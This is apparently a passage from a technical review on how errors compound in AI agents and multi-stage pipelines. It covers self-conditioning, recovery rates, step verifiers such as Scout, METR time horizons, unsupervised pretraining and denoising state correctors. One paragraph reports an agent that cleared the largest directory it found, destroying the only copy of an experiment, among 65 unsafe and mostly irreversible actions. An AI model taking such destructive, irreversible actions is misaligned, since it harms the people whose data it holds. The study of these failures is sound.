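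The experiment with rewritten histories avoids this problem. Sinha and colleagues chose the share of wrong answers themselves, so difficult sums were no more likely to follow a faulty history than a correct one. The experiment shows, on an artificial task, that mistakes in the history can cause more mistakes. We can't infer from it how much of the clustering in real agent runs has the same cause.

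Rahman and colleagues tried to trace causes by having a language model classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. This is consistent with a false belief leading to a series of failed commands. However, two judging models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new.

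### How often do agents recover?

Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs still solved the task after a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software and 19% in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. Software tests can reveal a mistake and confirm its repair, but terminal tasks often provide neither kind of feedback.

For comparison, the paper's figures imply that runs without a labelled mistake solved the task about 77% of the time in software and 51% in computer use. A first mistake was therefore associated with a drop of about five percentage points in software and more than 30 in computer use. Harder tasks may again explain some of this drop. The labels also don't account for every failure, since about half of the computer-use runs with no labelled mistake still failed. Rahman and colleagues describe such runs as failing gradually, without one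 decisive mistake.

Recognising a mistake did not seem to help. In 38.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it in its written reasoning. Within each field, agents that acknowledged the mistake solved the task about as often as those that did not. Both groups solved 76% of software tasks, and for computer use the rates were 18% with acknowledgement and 16% without. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and self-detection "directional", and the paper still has placeholders for some of the supporting results.

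Other studies define recovery differently. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted an error as recovered if the agent fixed that error without outside help, whether or not it finished the task. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than those in most agents, and used a language model to judge whether each wrong step was corrected by a later one.

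| Study | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The run solves the task after a first mistake | 72% in software, 19% in computer use |
| Duan and colleagues | The agent fixes the particular error | 54.8% in desktop and browser tasks, 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks |
| Li and Cai | A later step puts the wrong step right | 18.7% of wrong steps |
| Li and Cai | The agent puts right every error in the run | 14.2% of runs with errors |

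Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors and tested whether recovering from them was associated with finishing the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some. The runs with partial recovery may have been harder to begin with, since a run needs at least two errors to be in that group and only one to be in either of the others. This could explain why agents completed no more of them than of the runs with no recovery. Difficulty may also differ between the other two groups, so although recovery and completion are correlated, the gap between 60.0% and 20.6% can't be used to estimate how many more tasks agents would complete if they recovered more often.

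Models differ in how often they recover from errors. On desktop tasks where all three models compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Agents fixed 76.0% of errors when they had already fixed one of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% when the earlier error was of a different type. An agent may be reusing what worked before, though some types of error may also be easier to fix.

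Recovery times are evidence against the three-state model's assumption that every contaminated run has the same chance of recovery at each step. Duan and colleagues timed 600 recoveries in desktop and browser tasks, and half took two steps or fewer. If the chance of recovery were constant, the longest should have taken about 20 steps, but it took 78. Some errors are evidently much harder to fix than others, so an agent that hasn't recovered after several steps is probably facing one of the hard ones.

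Some mistakes can't be fixed. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Finding the first mistake

When an agent doesn't correct an early mistake, another model might find it and let the agent go back. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to read complete runs and name the step with the first mistake. In software, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the exact step in 26.8% of faulty runs, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.6, in 7.2%. In computer use, the scores ranged from 22.7% to 32.3%. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in only 21.9% of faulty software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. In biological data analysis, where the runs were much shorter,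 it named the exact step 63.2% of the time.

The judges seemed better at deciding whether a run contained any mistake, but this is partly an effect of the score. Rahman and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of faulty runs that a judge flags with the share of flagged runs that are faulty. 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs were faulty, so a judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%. The best judges scored 69.9% and 88.2%, and five of the six did worse on software than they would have by flagging every run. On the biological runs, where only 37% were faulty, the judges did much better than they would have by flagging every run.

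Rahman and colleagues then trained a small verifier called Scout, which has 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or wrong. They first trained it on explanations written by a larger model that had the human-verified labels, and then used reinforcement learning to reward labels that matched. Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from calling everything correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps it labels correctly and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps it catches. For runs with a mistake, the main part of the reward was

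$$R_{step} = R_c \cdot R_i$$

A verifier that calls every step correct has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$. It would score 0.5 if the reward averaged the two, but it scores 0 when they are multiplied.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large judges. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, only 0.6 points more than those of Gemini 3 Flash. On biological data analysis, which was not in its training data, Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

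The gain over the next-best verifier is about five tasks on Terminal-Bench and three of the 500 on SWE-bench, so the SWE-bench gain could easily be chance. These results show that Scout can be useful, but they are indirect evidence that it can locate mistakes, because choosing a good attempt doesn't require finding the exact step where a bad one went wrong. Scout also depends on tens of thousands of labelled steps, which a verifier trained without labels would not need.

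### Does success fall faster than independence predicts?

If mistakes cause more mistakes, agents might do worse on long tasks than their results on short tasks suggest. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest.

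Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. If errors were independent and a long task were equivalent to four short tasks in a row, a model with success rate $p$ on short tasks should succeed at $p^4$ of the long ones. They report this comparison for Qwen3 30B, which did worse than predicted. The same formula gives the following results for other models in the study.

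| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

On long tasks, Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted, and the other eight models did better. On medium tasks, which count as two short ones, six of the ten did worse, though GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only 0.2 points. The study therefore does not support a general rule in either direction.

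The predictions are also imprecise. The margin of error on Qwen3 30B's short-task score is 8.6 points, so its predicted success on long tasks ranges from 20% to 51%. The choice of four is also an assumption. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. This may be why partial-credit scores barely changed with task length for document processing but fell by half for software.

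Khanal and colleagues gave the agents a notepad whose contents appeared in the prompt at every step. The notepad did not improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on long tasks, and it lowered some. This resembles self-conditioning, because notes can preserve an agent's mistakes, but the researchers suggest the reason is that notes use up steps and space in the prompt.

Newer models also lose accuracy over long tasks. On *LongDS-Bench*, where an agent answers about 33 linked questions on the same data, five models from 2026 lost nearly 47 percentage points of accuracy on average between the first tenth of a task and the last. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.5% over whole tasks. *LongDS-Bench* attributes 52% to 69% of failures to long-horizon errors, such as using an earlier wrong result or losing track of which version of the analysis applies. But later questions also tend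 to be harder, as they may ask the agent to undo a change or combine several earlier results. Some of the decline would therefore probably occur even if the agent had made no earlier mistakes.

### METR's time horizons

Agents can complete increasingly long tasks even though their mistakes can spread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but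 warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

These results count against the claim that compounding error sets a low ceiling on what language models can do. Errors may still compound, though, because a lower error rate alone could explain the gain. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 60-minute horizon would mean a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute, and a 16-hour horizon about 0.07%. By the product rule, the model with the 16-hour horizon would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours.

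The running-sum task showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If every addition is a separate step, GPT-5's result requires an error rate of about one in 10,000. That assumption may not hold, since a model could add many numbers at once. But the models had similar trouble with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel.

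### Ordinary error or distribution shift?

Much of the failure in these studies is probably ordinary error. The first labelled mistake cannot have been caused by an earlier labelled one. It may occur because the task is unfamiliar to the model, which would be an external shift, but models also make mistakes on familiar tasks.

The step labels give a rough limit for the rest. Suppose again that each step depends only on the one before. If a wrong step did not make the next one more likely to be wrong, 3.0% of software steps would be wrong instead of 4.8%, and 5.3% of computer-use steps instead of 11.2%. Previous mistakes could therefore account for at most 37% of the wrong steps in software and 53% in computer use. Some of this excess comes from hard tasks, and some is inherited error, as when an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and then issues several commands that need it.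 Those commands may be exactly what the agent's training would lead it to write if the program were installed.

Self-conditioning is the strongest candidate for an out-of-distribution failure, because the model's own errors shift its input, and its accuracy with a correct history does not predict its accuracy with a faulty one. But the explanation Sinha and colleagues favour relies on familiar behaviour rather than unfamiliar input: the model picks up the pattern of mistakes and continues it, as it learned to do from ordinary text. Larger models handle long histories better, so if unfamiliarity were the main problem, they might also be expected to handle faulty histories better, but they did not.

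The two explanations suggest similar remedies. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains a model on situations its own mistakes lead to, and it rewards the model for reaching the right answer anyway. This training may partly explain why the Qwen3 thinking models were unaffected by wrong answers in their history, but Sinha and colleagues did not test its effect separately from that of removing earlier reasoning.

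## Does learning from unlabelled data make each stage more robust?

The prescription pipeline failed because its recogniser had been trained on little speech in the doctor's accent. The developers could collect transcribed recordings in that accent, but transcription is slow. *Pretraining* reduces the amount they need. The recogniser first trains on a large, varied collection of recordings without transcripts and learns a *representation* of sound, the list of numbers it computes before it outputs any words. *Fine-tuning* on a small transcribed set then teaches it to turn that representation into text. If the unlabelled collection includes the accent, fewer recordings in the clinic should be unlike those used in training.

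### Learning from speech without transcripts

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, pretrained speech models by hiding parts of a recording. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds.
2. The procedure hides about half of the sequence, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds.
3. A second network receives the rest and computes a context vector $c_t$ for each hidden position $t$.
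4. The model must pick out the true sound at $t$ from 101 candidates. The other 100 are distractors from other hidden positions in the same recording.

Each candidate is a code from an inventory of sound units that the model learns at the same time. If $q_t$ is the true code, the loss at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

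The sum runs over all 101 candidates, sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, and $\kappa$ is 0.1. A model that gives every candidate the same probability has a loss of $\ln 101$, or about 4.6. If the similarity is 0.8 for the true code and 0.2 for every distractor, the model gives the true code a probability of 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

After pretraining on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, a model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clean test recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. The test recordings were also audiobooks, so this result shows how much pretraining reduces the need for labels, but provides little evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar speech.

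### What a model learns to ignore

The distractors all come from the same recording as the true code, so the model can't use the speaker, microphone or room to tell them apart. It has to rely on what changes from moment to moment, which is mostly the speech. But the loss never compares two recordings directly, so it doesn't train the model to represent "fifteen" the same way in two accents. The model has to learn that during fine-tuning. *Wav2vec-Switch* (2021) adds such a comparison for noise by training on pairs of an original recording and a noisy version of it.

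Many image models also learn from such pairs. Developers alter each picture twice, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the model to give similar representations to the two copies and dissimilar ones to different pictures. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that, under certain assumptions, this training isolates whatever the two copies always share.

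They also trained models on rendered objects and tried to predict known properties of each scene from the representation, with a score of 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. After training with colour changes, the score was 0.10 for the object's hue and 0.61 for its position. After training with large crops, it was 0.87 for hue and 0.09 for position. A simple classifier could reliably identify the object only if the model was trained with both crops and colour changes.

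Developers who choose these alterations are therefore deciding, without labels, which information later stages will not need. A model that ignores colour will still work with a badly calibrated camera, but it may be useless to a stage that has to recognise inflamed skin. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in medical imaging.

### Gains without extra data

In an early test of robustness, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 2019) gave an image classifier a second task, predicting whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This requires no labels because the computer does the rotating. Texture may be enough to identify a zebra, but detecting whether the zebra is upside down requires information about its shape.

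The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Test | Labels only | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Error after training on partly wrong labels | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Detection of unfamiliar pictures | 91.4% | 96.2% |

The corruptions included noise, blur, fog and snow. The third row averages over training sets whose labels ranged from fully correct to random. The detection score is the chance that the model rates an unfamiliar picture as more anomalous than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so a developer who measured only this would have missed most of the benefit.

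Detection improved least in the hardest test, where the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The score rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, but the false-positive rate at 95% detection fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%. The corruptions were also artificial. Except in the test with wrong labels, the classifier learned the rotation task alongside its labels instead of beforehand, so most of these results concern self-supervised learning in general more than pretraining.

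### Unlabelled speech from the target domain

In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) tested pretraining under real changes in the type of speech. They pretrained models on every combination of audiobooks, TED talks and telephone calls, then fine-tuned each on ten hours of transcribed speech of one type. The table shows word error rates on audiobooks for models fine-tuned only on TED talks.

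| Unlabelled speech used in pretraining | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| TED talks | 23.4% |
| TED talks and telephone calls | 20.5% |
| TED talks and audiobooks | 12.8% |
| All three | 13.6% |

With ten hours of transcribed audiobooks instead, the model pretrained on all three types had an error rate of 10.4%. Unlabelled audiobooks therefore provided most of the benefit of labelled ones.

A larger model gave similar results. A conventional recogniser trained on transcribed audiobooks got 27.5% of words wrong on one set of telephone calls. The pretrained model, whose unlabelled data included telephone calls, got 13.0% wrong after fine-tuning on transcribed audiobooks and 7.7% after fine-tuning on transcribed calls. Across three telephone tests, pretraining closed 66% to 73% of the gap between the conventional recogniser and the pretrained model fine-tuned on calls. But the conventional recogniser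 also had a different design and no pretraining, so these percentages reflect more than the value of unlabelled calls. All the fine-tuned models also used a language model built from text of the target type, so a clinic would have to supply such text.

The amount of unlabelled speech matters too. A model that Hsu and colleagues pretrained on 450 hours of TED talks had an error rate of 23.1% on audiobooks. Adding 10 hours of unlabelled audiobooks to the pretraining data lowered the error rate to 21.8%, 100 hours to 18.8%, and 960 hours to 13.2%. If adapting to a new accent is like adapting to a new type of speech, the recordings from a clinic's first morning would help very little.

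### Mixed results on real shifts

The speech results look less typical beside those in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or country. The researchers added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and tested several ways of using them. The table shows the results of pretraining models on the unlabelled data before fine-tuning. All scores are for the shifted test data, and higher is better. The last column shows the score of a model trained with correct labels for the extra data, where the researchers could test this.

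| Task | Shift | Labelled data only | With pretraining | Extra data labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 | – |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years | 34.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Identifying animals | New cameras | 32.2 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Estimating wealth from satellites | New countries | 0.49 | 0.45 | – |
| Detecting toxic comments | Demographic groups | 66.6 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
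| Rating product reviews | New reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

Pretraining helped clearly with tumours and slightly with land use, where it closed about 6% of the gap to a model trained with labels. It did not help on the other four tasks. Noisy Student, a method that trains on pseudo-labels, improved results on the same two tasks. Four other methods did worse on both than training on labelled data.

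Part of the success with tumours came from training the model to ignore the right variation. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and the random colour changes used in training imitate those differences. Colour changes and other alterations had already raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabelled data. Developers have no comparably good alterations for text or molecules. The unlabelled animal pictures came from different cameras than the test pictures, so they did not cover the new conditions. Lack of coverage does not explain the result for wealth prediction, where pretraining failed even though the unlabelled images came from the test countries.

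The baselines were also stronger than they appear in the table, because many of the models had already been pretrained on general images or text. For those models, the experiment measured the value of a second round of pretraining on more specific data. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that broad pretraining alone was not enough for these shifts, though it might help when combined with other methods.

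### Do these verdicts hold for newer models?

Vision models trained without labels have become much more robust to some changes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains of 10 points over its predecessor, DINOv2, on artistic renderings of familiar objects, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. DINOv3 also had the best results on corrupted images, so the early finding on corruptions has held up at a much larger scale. *Align & Invert* (2025) found, on 100 images, that DINOv2's representation of an image changes little when the image is heavily blurred or shrunk.

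None of this overturns the WILDS results, because sketches and odd camera angles are a different problem from tissue slides and satellite images. For ordinary objects, training on captioned pictures from the web is also a strong alternative to training on unlabelled ones. *DINOv3* describes its classification results as comparable to those of models trained with captions or labels.

Robots are a harder test because a visual error changes what the robot does and therefore what it sees next. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) trained agents in one house and then changed how the surroundings looked. At the mildest of three levels of change, an agent that learned to see from scratch succeeded 52% of the time. An agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, one kept fixed while the agent trained, succeeded 72% of the time at that level and 66% at the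 third. Two other encoders pretrained without labels, I-JEPA and MAE, reached at most 47% and 35% at the mildest level. Combining DINOv2 with a different learning algorithm raised success to 88%, still below the 99% this agent achieved in its training house.

The best encoder also depends on the kind of change. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), robot policies learned to predict the features that a pretrained vision model would compute for a future camera image. DINOv2 features worked best under sensor noise and layout changes, while Qwen-ViT features worked best under lighting and background changes. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) likewise found no single best encoder across four simulated settings. It suggests that encoders trained on detailed internet photographs struggled with one simulator because its images look like cartoons.

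Freezing an encoder protects what it learned in pretraining but can leave out details the robot needs. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found that freezing DINOv2 lowered success on a set of manipulation tasks with no deliberate shift from 97.0% to 77.2%, about the same as training an encoder from scratch. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jones, Zhou and Pattinson got the best average results under severe visual shifts by fine-tuning only part of the encoder. Fine-tuning the whole encoder may therefore be the wrong choice for unfamiliar conditions, even if it works well in familiar ones.

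### Coverage, features or scale?

A pretrained model can be more robust because its data covered the new conditions, because its training task produced better features, or because it is larger and was trained on more data of every kind. Most comparisons change several of these at once. DINOv3, for example, differs from DINOv2 in its size, its data and its training method.

The evidence is clearest for coverage. Hsu and colleagues varied the mixture of unlabelled speech while keeping the model and the total of 450 hours fixed. Replacing half of the TED talks with audiobooks cut the error rate on audiobooks from 23.1% to 14.5%. Keeping all the TED talks and adding 960 hours of audiobooks cut it to 13.2%, so changing the mixture alone achieved nearly nine-tenths of that improvement. Coverage of the labelled data also matters. When audiobooks made up all 450 hours, the error rate was 15.7%, slightly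 higher than with the half-and-half mixture, probably because the model had no unlabelled speech like the TED talks used for fine-tuning.

Adding more data helped much less when it was the wrong type of speech. In the first table of speech results, adding some 2,300 hours of telephone calls lowered the error rate by 2.9 points, while adding 960 hours of audiobooks lowered it by 10.6. For a clinic that knows which accents to expect, recordings of those accents help far more than a larger general collection. Variety helps when the type of speech is not known in advance. Models pretrained on several types of speech usually did better on three types they had not been trained on, although they also had more hours of data.

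The rotation experiment is evidence that the extra task improves the model's features, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the same images and model size with and without it. The rotated copies add some variety, but no fog or noise.

In Baevski and colleagues' experiments with ten minutes of transcribed speech, roughly tripling the size of the model lowered the error rate on the harder audiobooks from 12.9% to 10.8%. Increasing the unlabelled speech from 960 to 53,200 hours lowered it further, to 8.2%. But the test used the same kind of speech as the training data, and a larger model may not improve as much on a new kind.

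### From a robust stage to a robust system

Suppose pretraining raises the recogniser's accuracy on the new accent from 70% to 90%, and the other two stages of the prescription pipeline each remain 95% accurate. By the product rule, the whole pipeline's accuracy rises from 63% to 81%. This assumes that the later stages handle the new recogniser's output as well as they handled the old one's. That may be false, since improving an upstream stage can make the whole system worse.

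The direct test is to replace only one stage and measure the final output under a shift. Robotics researchers can rarely do this, because a policy learns to interpret one encoder's numbers. The same numbers mean something else when they come from another encoder, so the policy has to be retrained after every swap. All the robot experiments above therefore measure an encoder and a newly trained policy together.

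The same is true of *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* (Chen, Sax and colleagues, 2020), in which robot policies received the outputs of frozen networks that had learned tasks such as estimating the orientation of surfaces. In simulation, a policy that learned from raw images reached its target 100% of the time in training but only 4% of the time after the colours of the table, floor or background changed. A policy using the surface-orientation network succeeded every time in both conditions. The researchers also ran navigation policies 594 times on a real robot in two buildings that were new to it. Policies using the pretrained networks completed about 70% of their runs, compared with 40% for policies trained from scratch, which did not do significantly better than policies with no camera input.

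These results show that robust perception can carry through to a robot's actions, but they are only indirect evidence for unlabelled pretraining, because most of the networks had learned their tasks from labels. They also suggest that it matters how the upstream network is tested. Better versions of a useful network generally led to better policies, but the ranking of networks depended on the task. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* could predict which encoders would produce successful policies, without training any, by measuring how well each encoder captured the structure of the scene.

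In a speech pipeline, one recogniser can replace another without changes to the later stages, because every recogniser produces text. When Papi and colleagues swapped recognisers, translation quality stayed level on clean speech but changed sharply in background noise, so an upstream stage's robustness can determine the final result even when ordinary tests show no difference. But the two recognisers differed in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much pretraining contributed. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to run the models that Hsu and colleagues compared through a fixed downstream stage, because *Robust wav2vec 2.0* reports only word error rates.

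Pretraining might also help a downstream stage with the self-induced shift. The recogniser's transcripts are unlabelled data, and developers could pretrain the extractor on thousands of them at little cost, so that its training data includes missing punctuation and misspelt drug names. The WILDS results for text suggest the gains would be modest, and a plausible error like "fifty" would still go undetected.

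## Can an unsupervised model correct the states passed between stages?

Even a robust stage sometimes passes on a bad output. Developers could train a separate model to correct the *states* passed between stages, such as an estimate of a patient's weight or the list of numbers that a network computes internally. They would record these states while the system handles ordinary inputs, then train the corrector on them. The states need no labels, because the corrector learns only which ones are common. In use, it would move an unusual state towards familiar ones before the next stage receives it.

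### How a denoiser finds the direction of correction

A *denoising autoencoder* is a network that learns to remove noise. Developers take a normal state $x$, add random noise to get $y$, and train the network to recover $x$ from $y$. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension, and training penalises the squared error. The best possible output $r(y)$ is then the average of all the normal states that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability:

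$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$$

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, give a short derivation of the direction in which this moves a state. Let $p(x)$ be the density of normal states, which is high where they are common, and let $g$ be the density of the noise. The density of noisy states is

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int g(y-x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

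Differentiating the bell curve $g$ brings down a factor of $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (x-y)\,g(y-x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the integral into an average over the states that could have produced $y$. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ then gives

$$\sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y = r(y) - y$$

The denoiser's correction is therefore a step in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. This holds at any noise level, but the density is that of the noisy states. As the noise shrinks, $p_\sigma$ approaches $p$, which leads to the result that Alain and Bengio (2012) proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*:

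$$r(x) - x = \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2)$$

The last term becomes negligible beside $\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

For example, suppose that a state is a single number, and that normal states follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The formula then gives

$$r(y) - m = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-m)$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1.5\,s^2$, the denoiser keeps 40% of any deviation from the mean and removes the rest.

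These results describe an ideal denoiser with unlimited data. A real one learns little about states far from normal because training rarely produces them, so it may be least reliable on the states that most need correcting. Its corrections also need not be the gradient of any density. If they were, their matrix of derivatives would be symmetric. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) measured the asymmetry of this matrix for an image denoiser and found it was about 2,400 times that of a simple blur. Guarantees that repeated corrections will converge often assume symmetry, and those guarantees do not cover this denoiser.

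### What correction does to growing errors

In the error-propagation bound, a stage turns an incoming error $e_{k-1}$ into an error of at most $\varepsilon + L e_{k-1}$. If a corrector then shrinks the error to a fraction $\rho$ of its size,

$$e_k \le \rho\,(\varepsilon + L e_{k-1})$$

If $\rho L < 1$, the bound stays finite however long the pipeline is. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.4$, it settles at 0.02. A weaker corrector with $\rho = 0.6$ gives $\rho L = 1.2$, so the bound still grows without limit, though more slowly than it would without correction.

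This illustration assumes that the corrector moves a state towards the right one. A denoiser moves it towards common ones. In the bell-curve example, a correct state three standard deviations from the mean would end up only 1.2 away. Let $\delta$ be the furthest that the corrector can displace a correct state. The bound becomes

$$e_k \le \rho\,(\varepsilon + L e_{k-1}) + \delta$$

and settles at $(\rho\varepsilon + \delta)/(1-\rho L)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.07 instead of 0.02. Correction then makes the bound slightly worse after one stage, at 0.014 instead of 0.01, but better from the second stage on.

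### State-reification networks

*State-Reification Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2019) puts such correctors inside neural networks. One example is a network that reads a string of binary digits and decides whether the number of 1s is odd. It needs only two internal states, "odd so far" and "even so far", but it stores its state as continuous numbers, which can drift away from both.

They built the corrector in two ways. One was a denoising autoencoder that corrects a layer's output in a single pass. The other was an *attractor network*, which feeds its output back into itself until the state settles. In networks that read sequences, it ran after every symbol. The training loss adds the error on the task to the denoiser's reconstruction error:

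$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

Training on the labelled task also adjusted the corrector's parameters, so the corrector was not purely unsupervised. For the sequence tasks, Lamb and colleagues therefore compared it with an ordinary network and with a network that had the same extra layers but no denoising loss. The second comparison isolates the effect of the denoising loss, the unsupervised part of the training.

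| Task | Training examples | Result with the denoising loss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 256 strings of 10 digits | More accurate than both controls, on new strings and on noisy ones |
| Are most digits 1s? | 100 strings of 11 to 35 digits | Better than the ordinary network on short new strings and long noisy ones, no difference on long new ones |
| Does a string obey a small grammar? | 50 to 800 strings | More accurate than both controls |
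| Is a string symmetrical? | 5,000 strings | Up to 70% fewer errors than either control |

The researchers expected the second task to be risky. A network must keep about 70 states apart to find the majority in a string of 35 digits, and a corrector that merges neighbouring states could lose the count. The odd-or-even task used ten-digit strings in both training and testing, so its result gives little evidence about drift over longer runs.

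Lamb and colleagues measured drift in a language model that wrote text one character at a time. After the model had generated 50 characters, the denoiser's reconstruction error was 3% higher than on real text. It was 12% higher after 180 characters and 34% higher after 300. This is direct evidence that the model's own output shifted its internal states. The researchers did not test whether correcting the drift improved the text.

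The researchers also tested image classifiers on *adversarial examples*, pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Network and attack | Ordinary | Same size, no correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 7-step attack | 33.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| Simple network, 200-step attack | 31.4% | 32.2% | 41.5% |
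| PreActResNet18, 20-step attack | 37.9% | – | 39.2% |
| WideResNet28-10, 20-step attack | 43.3% | – | 44.1% |

The gain was about ten points on the simple network but only about one on the two stronger ones. Part of the gain came from random noise in the corrector, which made attacks harder to calculate. In a separate comparison, correction raised accuracy from 33.4% to 40.1%, but only to 38.2% when the attack ran without the noise. All these networks had also been trained on labelled adversarial examples, so the results show that correction can add to supervised training, but not that it can replace it.

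### Steering a robot back to familiar positions

A robot can correct its state by moving. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, added a recovery policy to a robot arm that had learned by behaviour cloning. It works as follows:

1. An encoder $E$ turns each camera image $s$ into three coordinates $z$. Training makes these change by exactly the movement $a$ that the robot made, so that $E(s') = E(s) + a$, where $s'$ is the next image.
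2. A second network estimates the density $q(z)$ of the positions that the gripper visited in demonstrations. It takes into account where the object lay at the start and whether the gripper is open.
3. The recovery policy moves the gripper in the direction in which $q$ rises fastest.

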